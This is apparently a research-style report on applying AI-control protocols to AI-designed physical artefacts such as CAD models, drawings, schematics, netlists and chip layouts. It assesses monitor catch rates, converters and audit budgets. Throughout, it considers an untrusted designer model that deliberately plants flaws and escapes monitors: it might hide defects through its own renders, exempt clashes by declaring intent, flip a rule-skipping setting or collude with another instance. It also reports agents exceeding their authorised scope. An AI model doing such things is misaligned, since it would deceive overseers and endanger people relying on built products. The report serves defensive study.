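# Adapting AI-control protocols to CAD, schematics and physical design

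## AI-produced designs and five ways of supervising an untrusted designer

AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools over many steps with little human direction, now produce engineering designs as well as computer programs. They have laid out processors and circuit boards, and in 2026 one produced the concept for a floating wind turbine's foundation. AI control is a set of methods for getting useful work from such an agent when its users cannot rule out sabotage. Researchers developed these methods for software, where a second model can read the code and a computer can often run it within minutes. The design of a bracket or a chip is harder to supervise this way because somebody still has to build the object, and a flaw may stay hidden until a prototype breaks or a product fails in use.

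### What agents now design

Two reports from Verkor, a company that develops an AI agent for chip design, describe unusually long stretches of unsupervised work. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent, given a 219-word requirements document, some manuals and standard tools, produced the layout of a complete processor in 12 hours. The processor runs RISC-V, an open instruction set. The agent first wrote and reviewed a proposal. It then wrote the processor's modules and a test for each, and ran test programs on both a simulation of the assembled design and Spike, a reference simulator for RISC-V, comparing the two as the programs ran. One mismatch led it to a bug in the design, in which the processor executed an instruction that it should have discarded after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent reworked the circuit for speed and reached a clock rate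 of 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz in the requirements document.

In the second, larger project, described in *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) asked the agent for hardware that carries out TurboQuant, a published method for shrinking a language model's working memory. Over about 80 hours, the agent designed an accelerator with 5,129 floating-point units and fitted it at 125 MHz to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture.

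These are a developer's claims about its own product, and neither report describes a manufactured chip. Some in the industry also objected that the models behind the agent may have been trained on open RISC-V designs, which would have made the first task easier. That objection applies less to the accelerator, since its developers know of no earlier hardware for the method. However, because of a lack of simulation servers, the agent could test the accelerator design running a full language model only with a very short context of 64 tokens.

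In a similar example with circuit boards, the agent also built what it designed. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, asked in plain words for a notch filter, a circuit that removes a single frequency, to remove the 60 Hz hum of the mains. An agent running on the model Claude Opus 5.5 set the numerical requirement and designed the board. After a person agreed to its plan, the agent built the board with a robot arm and desktop machines and measured the result, all in 2 hours 39 minutes with no human action. The board cut the hum by 50.6 dB, exceeding the 40 dB requirement, but its gain at 1 Hz fell by 1.29 dB, more than the 0.6 dB allowed by the agent's own test. Zhou and colleagues compare the board to the work of a capable newcomer. Nijhawan (2026), in *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer*, presents a similar vendor's claim that one engineer, using software from the company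 Quilter, took a two-board Linux computer from schematic to fabrication-ready layout in under a week.

For large structures, the nearest case is the wind turbine foundation. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent's foundation concept for a 20 MW turbine needs 8.1 per cent less steel than a human-designed reference. The China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, granted the concept Approval in Principle after three rounds of questions and some refinements to the design. The approval covers only the concept, and people still have to do all the detailed design.

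Other work is less optimistic. In *PCBRouteAgent*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built an agent that draws the copper connections on circuit boards, and found that completing the connections fell well short of producing an electrically validated board. Ahmed, Chen and Fuge (2026), in the *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, call AI "more promise than practice" in real-world engineering design. Supervision can become a problem before that changes, because an agent's designs need only be good enough for somebody to build them.

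### What a reviewer receives

Unlike a program, which reviewers read as text, a physical design reaches them as one or more of six kinds of artefact, each of which leaves out some information about the design.

In mechanical design, a CAD (computer-aided design) model describes the shape of a part or an assembly. Engineering files usually store it as a boundary representation, which describes the solid exactly by its faces, edges and vertices. The geometry does not record the design intent, such as what a hole or a rib is for, and a correct shape does not guarantee a working mechanism. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), a benchmark for AI-designed mechanisms, therefore evaluates designs by their function. For example, a clamp may use any means of actuation as long as it closes, holds an object and releases it.

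An engineering drawing adds the dimensions and tolerances a workshop needs to make the part. A tolerance is the amount by which the finished part may differ from a specified dimension. A shaft with a perfect CAD model can still jam in its bearing if the drawing permits too large a diameter. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), a library of instructions for AI agents, includes one skill that turns a text description into a CAD model and another that checks a drawing for missing dimensions and faulty tolerances.

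Electronic designs begin with a schematic, a diagram that shows components as symbols and their connections as lines. A netlist lists those connections, such as one between a pin of an amplifier and one end of a resistor. Design software can check either one against connectivity rules, but Dumont, Herbert and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRCY* that existing tools cannot verify that the connections make sense for the particular parts, for example that the resistors around a voltage regulator produce the intended voltage.

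Designers of digital chips usually start by writing code in a language such as Verilog. The code describes the chip at register-transfer level (RTL), which means it specifies how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock. Synthesis software converts the RTL into a netlist of logic gates, and other software then places the gates and routes the wires. The result is the layout, which is the geometry of every layer that the factory will make. Circuit boards also have a layout, which fixes the position of each part and copper trace.

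Agents often produce these artefacts indirectly. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), coding agents design analog chips by writing programs that output the netlists and layouts. Humans supply the specification and acceptance criteria, and look at layout images at set milestones. A reviewer can read the program, but the factory works from the layout, so reading the program is only an indirect check on what the factory will make.

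### One untrusted model, one trusted model, ten audits

The control problem involves two AI models. The untrusted model is capable enough to produce the designs, but it might deliberately put a flaw in one. The trusted model is weaker, but its users are confident that it is not sabotaging anything. The users also have ordinary engineering software and a small budget for audits, which are costly examinations by experts, analysis or physical testing whose results they accept as reliable.

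Suppose a firm receives 200 designs a month and can audit only ten. If it picked the ten at random, a flawed design would have a 5 per cent chance of being audited. A monitor, which can be a model or a program, is useful if it raises that chance. Its catch rate is the share of flawed designs that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound designs that it flags. When nearly all 200 designs are sound, a monitor with a false alarm rate much above 5 per cent flags more designs than the experts can audit. Human attention is already scarce where nobody suspects sabotage. Krishna and colleagues name human review as the major bottleneck in their second project.

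In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, which is the main reason to take the assumption of an untrusted model seriously. A clean test record does not remove this concern, since the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Five protocols use the two models and the audit budget in different ways.

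In trusted monitoring, the trusted model reads every design and scores how suspicious it is. The highest-scoring designs go to an audit, and the rest go ahead.

Untrusted monitoring uses a second instance of the untrusted model, which is likely to understand the engineering better, to do the scoring. Its users must then guard against the two instances cooperating.

Resampling means asking the untrusted model for the same design several times and comparing the results. A feature that appears in only one version is a reason to look closer.

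Defer-to-trusted replaces a suspicious design with one from the trusted model or another trusted source, such as a human engineer. The replacement is safer but will often be a worse design.

Trusted editing keeps the suspicious design and has the trusted model repair it. This preserves more of the untrusted model's work, provided the trusted model can find and fix the part that matters.

A firm would normally combine several of these protocols, using monitoring and resampling to decide which designs look suspicious, and deferring and editing to handle the ones that do. All five are specific versions of much broader advice. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes auditability, runtime assurance, legibility and human oversight among its ten principles, and each of the five protocols needs some of all four.

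### Accidental and deliberate flaws

Whether a designer miscalculated or meant a bracket to crack makes a large difference to the design of checks, even though the cracked bracket is equally dangerous either way. Writers on AI risk tend to distinguish the two cases. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plain errors from misalignment, where the system pursues an objective other than the one its users intended, and from manipulation by an outsider. It adds that the system itself can be the source of harm, for instance by concealing failure modes. The International AI Safety Report 2026 makes a similar distinction, at least as presented in Inside Privacy's law-firm-style digest, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which lists reliability failures and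 loss of control under separate headings.

Most of the evidence on AI-made designs concerns accidents. *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with engineers, founders and researchers and describes a "verification gap", in which generative systems produce plausible shapes that satisfy the visible constraints but violate hidden ones, such as fatigue life or the limits of a manufacturing process. Two well-documented cases come from testing in the notch filter project. The agent's first test plan measured 25 frequencies, none of them between 56.2 and 68.1 Hz, so it would have missed the notch and rejected a correct board. The agent found that mistake in simulation before it built anything. Later, its program for the oscilloscope, which served as an independent check on the measurements, captured only six of the 96 test frequencies because it did not wait for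 the instrument to finish.

Nothing suggests intent in either case. But the same agent had written the requirement, the acceptance test and the measurement software, and a reader of the faulty oscilloscope program could not have told from the code alone whether the gap was careless or deliberate. Under the assumptions of AI control, passing a test that the designer wrote is weak evidence, and the users would want at least the acceptance test to come from another source.

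A designer that plants a flaw deliberately may take the checks into account, whereas accidental errors occur wherever the agent's knowledge runs out, so a catch rate measured on accidental errors is best read as an optimistic estimate for sabotage. The rate is still useful, because a check that misses most accidental errors is unlikely to do better against deliberate flaws. Reducing accidental errors can also make sabotage harder to catch. Göpfert and colleagues expect human oversight to slacken as errors become rarer, making each remaining error more likely to get through, and the same would presumably hold for deliberate flaws.

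### Three assumptions under strain

The protocols were developed for software, so any account of how they would work on physical designs is mostly inference from engineering verification, hardware security, reliability theory and tests of AI models on design work. Three of the protocols' assumptions carry over badly to physical designs.

One assumption is that the monitor can read the output. A language model reads code as programmers write it, but a boundary representation or a chip layout is a large set of coordinates, and how well models read drawings is a separate question. Models can misunderstand text too. Krishna and colleagues saw models treat Verilog, which describes circuits that all operate at once, as a program that runs line by line. One agent reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the critical path, the slowest route a signal takes through the chip. It eventually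 corrected itself using timing reports from the design tools. A trusted model is weaker than that agent, and if it reads only the code, it has no timing reports to help it correct such a mistake.

The protocols also depend on learning the ground truth about a design quickly and cheaply, meaning whether the built product does what it should when tested or used. For the notch filter this took under three hours, which is about as favourable as hardware gets, since the circuit has eight working components and a frequency sweep shows whether it meets its limits. The wind turbine foundation is at the other extreme. Its designers checked its fatigue life over 25 years of service in simulation, but Yu and colleagues concede that extreme local wave loads ultimately need wave-basin tests or prohibitively large simulations, and that any claim about surviving a typhoon needs a full-scale prototype. Chips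 fall in between, because a mask set for the newest process costs over $30 million by Krishna and colleagues' estimate and the product cannot be patched afterwards. An audit that ends in analysis rather than a physical test gives only a prediction of ground truth, so users who rely on its verdict are trusting the analysis as well as the experts.

Deferring and editing depend on the third assumption, that users can replace a bad output without changing anything around it. A programmer can often swap one function for another that accepts the same inputs and returns the same results. Physical parts share loads, heat, space and current, so replacing one tends to affect its neighbours. To fix the sag at 1 Hz, the agent in the notch filter project proposed dividing every resistance by ten and multiplying every capacitance by ten. In simulation, the new board meets the limit, but it draws ten times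 as much current from the source. For a 10 V signal at 10 kHz, the current reaches 15 mA, the full rating of the equipment driving the board, so whoever approves the repair has to check the driving circuit too.

This effect is notorious in chip design. Krishna and colleagues explain that a late change to the RTL means discarding some of the earlier work and risks adding more bugs. Their second report is more encouraging because the newer agent can restructure large parts of a design when the timing target changes, but that agent is the untrusted model. If a firm replaces a flagged block with a trusted version and then has the agent refit the rest of the chip around it, the refitted parts are new untrusted output that the monitor has to score again.

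## Turning CAD models, drawings and schematics into something a monitor can read

A language model cannot score a CAD solid or a chip layout until a program converts it into images or text. Every conversion discards some information, and a monitor cannot flag a flaw in what was discarded.

Who runs the converter matters as much as the format. If the untrusted model supplies its own pictures of the part with a CAD file, it controls what the monitor sees, and the pictures may leave out a flaw, for example by never showing the underside. Users should therefore run the converter themselves, on the same file that goes to the workshop or factory. Any picture, summary or script from the untrusted model also needs checking.

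Converters also sometimes fail to produce usable output. Valverde, Xie-Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint2CAD*, ran an open drafting pipeline on 30,237 synthetic parts. It produced no usable drawings or pictures for 312 of them (1 per cent) because their geometry was defective. At that rate, a firm with 200 designs a month would see about two failures. It should audit or reject those designs, since they have not been monitored.

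### Rendered views and dimensioned drawings

A rendered view is a shaded picture of a solid from one direction. It shows the visible shape but not the far side, internal cavities or exact dimensions. A dimensioned drawing restores some of this, with dashed lines for hidden edges and numbers for sizes, but it also leaves things out. The pipeline in *Blueprint2CAD*, for example, omits the line where a rounded corner blends smoothly into a flat face. A reader also has to combine several flat projections to work out the solid.

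Valverde and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can do a basic version of that task. They used 1,000 parts, half with mostly flat and cylindrical faces and half with freeform surfaces. For each part, a model received a drawing of the front and a rendered view from one of six directions, and had to say whether both showed the same part, which was true for half of the pairs. The six models were right 52% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the six is its developer's strongest model, so they are reasonable stand-ins for a trusted model.

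A firm could use the same question to check that a drawing belongs to the CAD model it came with. A "No" would then count as a flag, and a mismatched pair as a flawed design. On that reading, the results of Valverde and colleagues for drawings without dimensions convert as follows:

| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Catch rate with step-by-step reasoning | False alarm rate with step-by-step reasoning |
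|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 27% | 83% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95% | 64% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% | 30% | 76% | 40% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 98% | 91% | 33% | 24% |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 85% | 60% | 92% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73% | 39% | 79% | 55% |

Each model is biased towards "Yes" or "No", and that bias accounts for most of its errors. Mistral Small catches nearly every mismatch only because it rejects nearly everything. GPT-5.6 Luna is the most balanced, but it would still flag about 60 of 200 designs that are almost all sound. If the firm drew its ten audits at random from those 60, a mismatched design would have roughly an 11 per cent chance of being audited, compared with 5 per cent with no monitor.

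No model was significantly more accurate when the drawings included dimensions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, with its catch rate falling from 54 to 33 per cent.

Much of the difficulty comes from the change of viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 98 per cent of the matching pairs when the rendered view showed the part from the right, but 46 per cent when it showed the part from above. Qwen3-VL 8B fell from 89 to 21 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 also rejected more of the mismatched pairs in the view from above, so part of the drop comes from a greater tendency to answer "No".

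Valverde and colleagues then told the models to reason step by step about the outline, the proportions, the holes and slots, and how the drawing would look from the other viewpoint. No model improved significantly, and Qwen3-VL 8B lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The reasoning mainly shifted the models' biases, and Mistral Small went from a strong bias towards "No" to a fairly strong bias towards "Yes". A false alarm rate measured with one prompt therefore doesn't predict the rate with another. Training on 20,000 practice pairs also helped little. Qwen3-VL 8B gained one to four points and leaned further towards "No".

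Users who control the converter can remove the change of viewpoint by rendering the part from the same side as the drawing. A second experiment suggests this helps a good deal. Valverde and colleagues used image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, to find the part matching each drawing among 10,000. With known viewpoints, the four encoders ranked the right part first for 60 to 65 per cent of the drawings. Without them, the best encoder reached 43 per cent. Even a crude comparison of outlines reached 49 per cent with known viewpoints. One encoder found 16 per cent of the parts using front and back views together, but 53 per cent using top and left views. If language models behave similarly, a monitor with room for two pictures should get a top view and a side view.

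All of these figures probably overstate how well the models would monitor real designs. The mismatched pairs showed entirely different parts, whereas a flawed bracket may differ from a sound one only in the radius of a single corner. The drawings were also clean and synthetic, without tolerances, section views or title blocks.

### Solids as text, and the scripts behind them

CAD systems exchange solids in STEP, a standard plain-text file format. Each numbered line defines one item and points to others, so a product refers to a shape, the shape to its faces, and the faces to their edges and points. STEP preserves the exact geometry, but a reader must follow hundreds of references to work out the overall shape. The median part in the *Blueprint2CAD* collection has 37 faces and 190 edges, and real parts often have more.

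Ordinary software can condense a CAD file. NIST (2021), the American standards institute, documents a free program that turns a STEP file into spreadsheets and views of the part. A small program could use similar data to list the diameter and position of every hole. A language model can compare that list with written requirements far more easily than it can judge a picture. However, the list will include only what the program extracts, so a table of holes will not show a flaw in a rib.

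Tolerances need separate attention because a STEP file may store them as graphics rather than as data. A test plan for STEP software from MBx-IF, an industry forum that tests the exchange of product data, distinguishes these two kinds of annotation. The graphical kind preserves the exact appearance of a note, but only a human can read it. A spreadsheet made from such a file may have no usable tolerances, in which case the monitor would have to read them off an image.

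A part's feature history lists the operations that built it in a CAD program, such as sketching an outline, extruding it and drilling a hole. This is easier to follow than the finished solid. A script that generates the part records much the same information in code. Both keep the dimensions the designer chose and the dependencies between them, and a name like "coolant port" hints at what a feature is for. A STEP file normally contains only the final solid, so users have to ask for the history or script separately.

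That brings back the problem of the converter, because the untrusted model wrote the script. The names and comments in it are unverified, and the solid in the delivered file may not be the one the script produces. The simplest safeguard is for users to run the script in their own CAD software and manufacture from the result. If they need to use the delivered file, they have to compare its solid with the one from the script.

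### Recording why the pipe passes through the wall

Even a perfect conversion of the geometry leaves out the design intent. Song (2026) argues in *Engineering as Code* that this gap has held back the automatic checking of physical designs more than any weakness of AI models. Song's main example is a pipe that passes through a wall. Building-design software looks for overlapping solids, and it reports the pipe because the model of the wall has no opening there. The geometry doesn't show whether the pipe was meant to pass through the wall. According to Song, designers get so many of these reports that they learn to ignore them and miss the genuine errors. Checkers that identify objects by name have a related problem, since a rule for objects whose names begin with "SERVER" can miss a server named after its manufacturer.

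Song's remedy is to record the design intent before any geometry exists, in a declarative language that states what a design contains and how its parts relate, but not the steps for drawing it. One text file might declare a server that is two slots high and draws 600 W. Another declares that the server mounts in a particular rack and must not be deeper than the rack allows, and a third gives its position. CAD software then works from these declarations. Because the relationship between a pipe and a wall would be recorded, a checker could avoid reporting a clash where the pipe is meant to pass through the wall. Other rules become short, such as a 12-line Python rule that adds up the load on each power outlet and compares it with the outlet's rating.

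The evidence for the proposal is thin. The proposal has a single author, and the samples are small: a telecoms rack installation, a data centre in a container and a mechanical keyboard, each with 29 to 42 files. Song reports in the introduction that the prototype checks 64 rules on the rack installation in under 200 milliseconds, but the evaluation of that sample times only 30 rules. Song also planted 15 violations in the rack installation, such as overloaded outlets and two servers in the same slots, and the prototype found all 15 without a false alarm. This is a fair test of whether the rules work as written, but it doesn't estimate how many flaws would fall outside them, and Song ran no existing checker for comparison.

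The prototype cannot yet lay out pipes or cables, so it has not tested the argument about the pipe in the wall. It also reports a gap of minus 600 mm between two racks in the unmodified rack sample. Taken literally, this means the racks overlap, yet the sample passes with one warning.

For AI control, it matters who writes the declarations. If the untrusted model declares that a pipe belongs in a wall, the overlap disappears from the report, and the monitor has only the model's claim that it was intended. The approach looks more useful if people declare the relationships that matter for safety and the untrusted model fills in the rest. Exemptions from rules raise the same issue. Song wants each exemption to name an approver and trigger extra checks later, but the prototype offers only a setting that skips a rule. Users would have to prevent the untrusted model from changing that setting.

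### A translator that nobody has to trust

Electronic schematics are easier to convert, because design software can export them as netlists without using images. A netlist keeps the components, pins and connections but omits notes and the page layout, which engineers use to group components by function. For a small circuit board, the netlist is short enough to read. A netlist of logic gates is harder to read, because synthesis breaks every sum and comparison into tiny logical steps and scatters them.

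RTL keeps that arithmetic visible, and a language model can read it without conversion. But RTL omits wiring delays and everything else about the physical chip. A monitor that reads the untrusted model's RTL still needs some assurance that the netlist matches it, and sometimes there is no RTL to read.

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, rebuilding readable RTL from a netlist. A language model examines how the circuit's outputs respond to chosen inputs and proposes a formula. Software turns the formula into RTL where it can, and the model writes the rest. Separate tools then try to prove that the new RTL and the original circuit give the same output for every input. If they find an input for which the two differ, the model revises its formula. In one circuit, a sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed minus 512. The model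 inferred that the circuit stored the sum as a signed ten-bit number, and the proof succeeded after that correction.

Recovered RTL can be much easier to read than the netlist. The largest netlist had 91,584 gates, and the RTL recovered from it is a sum of 13 products with 25 operators. No tool could easily prove the two equivalent in one step, so Tang and colleagues built an intermediate circuit and proved it equivalent first to the netlist and then to the RTL.

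They obtained proofs for all 30 netlists they tried. They also tested 100 circuits for which they had only a truth table, which lists the output for every input. All 100 translations matched their tables, but only 80 were readable RTL. The other 20 still described the circuit bit by bit. The same language model without the specialised tools produced 81 correct translations, 74 of them readable.

This translator can be an untrusted model, because a wrong translation fails the proof and an unhelpful one is visibly unreadable. To pass the proof, a translation must also include any exceptions. In three of the translations made without the specialised tools, the model wrote a general formula and then listed a few inputs to be handled separately. It could not have matched the truth table otherwise, and a monitor can investigate why those inputs are treated differently.

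Users still have to trust the proof software and treat any result other than a proof as a failure. Tang and colleagues point out that an earlier tool, WolFEx, reported success whenever its checker ran out of time without finding a difference. *RTLREX* records a timeout as "unknown". The proof does not cover names and comments in the new RTL, and it cannot show that the original circuit was what the customer wanted. The method also works only on combinational circuits, whose outputs depend only on their present inputs. It would not be enough for a processor, which stores data from one clock tick to the next.

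### A mechanical counterpart

By analogy, a language model could study a finished solid and propose a short, readable script for building it. Trusted CAD software would run the script, and a separate program would compare the new solid with the original. The comparison is the weak point, because mechanical engineering has no commonly used equivalent of a proof over all inputs.

The nearest established practice comes from data exchange. CAx-IF's *Recommended Practices for Geometric and Assembly Validation Properties* (2023) describes how to check whether a solid has transferred correctly from one CAD system to another. The sending system calculates the solid's volume, surface area and centroid (its geometric centre) and writes them into the STEP file. The receiving system converts the solid, recalculates the three properties and compares them with the values in the file. The transfer counts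 as valid if they agree within a tolerance both sides have accepted. These figures are widely available. PTC's *About Exchanging Validation Properties* says that the company's CAD software writes all three when it exports a solid, though users have to switch on the equivalent figures for assemblies.

Different shapes can have the same volume, surface area and centroid. For example, a plate of 100 by 60 by 10 mm might have two bolt holes, each 20 mm from the centre on opposite sides. If a conversion error moves both holes outwards by 5 mm, these three properties stay the same, but the bolts no longer fit. A conversion can also lose a small feature without exceeding the tolerance. A 5 mm hole through the same plate removes about 196 cubic millimetres, or a third of one per cent of its volume.

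A stricter method in the CAx-IF document adds sample points on each face, and the receiving system checks that the converted face still passes close enough to them. This would catch the displaced holes. For assemblies, the sending system can record the number of components at each level and their positions. Users could also subtract each solid from the other in CAD software and look at what remains, which reveals even small differences if the software subtracts correctly.

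The document excludes annotations and hidden elements from the part-level figures by design, so changing a tolerance or note does not affect those figures. Other recommended practices cover annotations.

A more basic limit is that agreement between the stated and recalculated figures shows only that the file arrived intact, so an untrusted model could still send a flawed bracket that passes the check. The figures are useful for checking the user's own conversions, or for comparing the solid from a rerun script with the delivered one. Even an exact match in shape would establish less than the equivalence of two combinational circuits, which shows that they compute the same function. Two brackets of identical shape can fail at different loads if one is made of a weaker alloy.

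### Showing the monitor only what changed

Many designs are revisions of an earlier one. If experts have already approved the earlier version, users can show the monitor only the differences, so it has far less to read. Programmers do this routinely with version-control software, which lists the lines that changed. Song's language describes equipment in separate text files, so users can do the same there. Moving a server from slot 10 to slot 12 changes one line in a layout file, and a new power figure changes the file that describes the server.

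Ordinary CAD and building models are hard to handle this way. Song notes that IFC, the exchange format for buildings, permits several equivalent ways of writing the same model, so the text can change even when the design hasn't. A canonical form would remove these differences. Software also has to match faces in the new version to faces in the old one. Labels that stay with a face through every revision would help, and MBx-IF's *CAx Recommended Practices* include one on persistent identifiers, updated in March 2026.

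Users can also compare shapes directly by rendering the old and new versions from the same camera positions and marking the areas that differ. This avoids the change of viewpoint that caused so much trouble in *Blueprint2CAD*. Subtracting the solids from each other also isolates material added or removed inside the part, which the renders don't show.

An accurate list of changes can still omit information the monitor needs. For example, a server two slots high that moves to slot 12 also occupies slot 13. If another device is already in slot 13, its entry has not changed, so the list omits it. The same problem occurs in mechanical parts when thinning a rib puts more load on an unchanged weld. Users can reduce the risk by including neighbouring parts in the comparison and by running the automatic rules on the whole design after every revision.

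The comparison also needs a sound starting point, because a flaw in the approved version never shows up as a change. Revisions that look harmless individually can look harmful when combined. It is therefore safer to compare each new version with the last one that experts audited than with the previous one, though the list of changes grows with each revision.

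## Trusted monitoring when the monitor does not know the engineering domain

A monitor can receive a complete, readable design and still lack the engineering knowledge to evaluate it. A trusted model may parse every line of a hole table without detecting that two of the holes are too close together for the load. This matters because the model's suspicion scores determine which designs the experts examine.

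### What a suspicion score is worth

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 designs, ten of them flawed, and its experts can audit 50, or 5 per cent. If the firm picks the 50 at random, there is about a 60 per cent chance that all ten flawed designs go ahead unexamined. If it audits the 50 most suspicious designs instead, the result depends on whether the scores have anything to do with flaws:

| How the firm picks 50 designs | Flawed designs audited (average) | Sound designs audited (average) | Catch rate |
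|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | 49.5 | 5% |
| By the scores of a monitor that follows the engineering fairly well | 6 | 44 | 60% |
| By the scores of a monitor that cannot follow it | 0.5 | 49.5 | 5% |

The better monitor finds twelve times as many flawed designs as random choice would, even though 44 of its 50 flags are false alarms. The other monitor also scores every design, but it may rate cluttered drawings as more suspicious than tidy ones, or rare materials as more suspicious than common ones. Unless clutter or rare materials correlate with flaws, its top 50 are no better than a random 50, and they could be worse if the flawed designs happen to look tidier.

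A firm needs a separate catch rate for each domain, because an average across domains can hide poor performance in one of them. If half of the designs are circuit boards and half are castings, and the monitor catches 60 per cent of the flawed boards but 5 per cent of the flawed castings, its overall catch rate is a respectable-looking 32.5 per cent, even though the castings get no more protection than random audits would give them.

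### How much current models understand

Engineering benchmarks show whether a model can read a design and answer questions about it, but they don't measure its catch rate at a fixed audit rate. A model that can't do these tasks is unlikely to be much better than random selection at choosing which designs to audit.

*MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a monitor's job. It contains nearly 21,000 questions, produced by AI models and experts, about 3,281 mechanical drawings from textbooks, handbooks and design platforms. Eight of its ten tasks involve reading a drawing or reasoning about it, such as finding a dimension or matching two views. The other two involve judging the drawing. In anomaly detection, a model looks for errors, and in consistency judgment, it decides whether the drawing agrees with itself and with drafting standards. For some questions in these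 two tasks, experts used CAD software to introduce errors similar to planted flaws, for example by removing a necessary dimension or inserting a wrong size.

| Model | Anomaly detection | Consistency judgment | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 83% | 77% |
| GLM-4.6V | 74% | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 49% | 60% |
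| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 40% | 43% |

None of these models is the newest of its kind, so they are plausible stand-ins for a trusted model, and their scores differ widely. The scores need some caution because a single accuracy figure combines missed errors with false alarms. Also, the official answer to many of the questions is the one several strong models agreed on, and experts checked only a sample, so errors the models share may count as correct.

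Full-size engineering sheets are harder. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 mechanical, architectural and transportation drawings, and gave credit only for answers that got all the essential content right. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average of 53 per cent across the three fields. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reached 47 per cent, and the weakest model, Qwen3.6-Flash, 13 per cent. Annotators with an engineering background checked every reference answer against its drawing, so people can evidently answer these questions, although this is not a measured human score.

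Designing is a different skill from reviewing, but design benchmarks show how uneven a model's knowledge can be. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 design tasks in nine fields, most of which are scored by running the result in a simulator or a test program. The best model, o3, passed 34 per cent of its attempts overall and 63 per cent in robotics. In analog chip design, all 12 models failed every attempt, although every task has a reference design that meets all the requirements. Today's untrusted designers are much more capable than these models, but a firm's trusted model might come from that generation.

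Two publications from the second half of 2026 deal with electrical schematics. In *Circuit-MLLM*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that a specialist model that locates the components and traces the connections before answering scores 25 per cent higher on average than GPT-5.1. *CircuitReason-1k* (2026) collects 1,000 textbook problems that start from a circuit diagram and end in a derived answer. In such problems, misreading one component can invalidate an otherwise correct derivation.

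The evidence on geometric tolerances is thinner. These tolerances limit the form or position of a feature, such as how flat a face must be or how far a hole may lie from its ideal position. Kou and colleagues test them only within broader tasks, so no score isolates them. The closest score is for dimensions and annotations, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview was right 88 per cent of the time. Reading a tolerance is presumably easier than judging whether it suits the part. Even a leading AI designer has trouble with the values that tolerances govern. According to *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can rebuild the main shape of a part from its drawing, but some of its CAD models have misplaced holes or wrong dimensions where parts fit together.

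### Misreading a value, or not knowing that it is dangerous

A monitor can miss a flaw because it misreads the design or because it lacks engineering knowledge. Dumont and colleagues give the example of a chip whose input pin tolerates 1.8 V on a board that feeds it 3.3 V, an error that can damage the chip or make it malfunction silently. A monitor might lose track of a line on the schematic and never notice that the pin connects to the 3.3 V supply, which a better file format may fix. It might also trace the connection correctly without knowing that 3.3 V is too much, and then no file format will help unless somebody adds the limit for that pin.

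Users can tell the gaps apart by asking the same questions twice, once with pictures and once with exact text. *Separating perception from reasoning in vision-language models* (2026) describes such a test, with 17 models and 210 crystal structures. The improvement from pictures to text measures how much a model would gain from reading pictures more accurately. The errors that remain with exact text come from other causes, such as weak domain knowledge or faulty reasoning. A firm could run the same comparison on a few dozen of its past designs.

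Results for circuit boards suggest that a small model can answer questions about a design much less accurately from a PDF schematic than from structured text. *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 yes-or-no questions about eight open-source boards, covering connections, datasheets and simulated voltages. On a quarter of these questions, the small model GPT-5.4 Nano was right 43 per cent of the time when given the schematic as a PDF and 88 per cent when given a compact structured text. The reported precision and recall imply that always answering "Yes" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The text had an advantage because it included simulation results, which schematics don't show. Schematics do show connections, but the model still answered only 57 per cent of the questions about them correctly from the PDF.

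With structured text, the best of four models reached 93 per cent on the full set. Most of the remaining errors were on the datasheet questions, where a knowledge gap would show up, but poor searching of the datasheets could also cause them.

Reading a large drawing requires working out how its parts relate to each other, as well as recognising numbers. Li and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by the stage at which the model failed. Misunderstanding a local detail caused 12 per cent of the errors, linking a detail to the wrong object caused 17 per cent, and failing to work out how parts of the drawing relate caused 47 per cent. Another 23 per cent came from the engineering reasoning that followed, so most of the failures happened before the model had to make an engineering judgement.

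### Training the monitor on engineering data

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples from one domain, can address both gaps, but the choice of examples matters. Deng, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *IndustryForge-27B*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 52,000 CAD examples and raised its average on four CAD benchmarks by 34 percentage points, to 64 per cent. Almost all of the improvement was in writing code, so the training improved the model much more as a designer than as a monitor. The share of correct scripts for single parts rose from 8 to 78 per cent, and the pass rate for code that operates commercial CAD software rose from 28 to 73 per cent. On questions about drawings, the reported averages imply a rise of only about four points, from 84 to 88 per cent, which is not surprising because only 4,000 of the training examples were of that kind.

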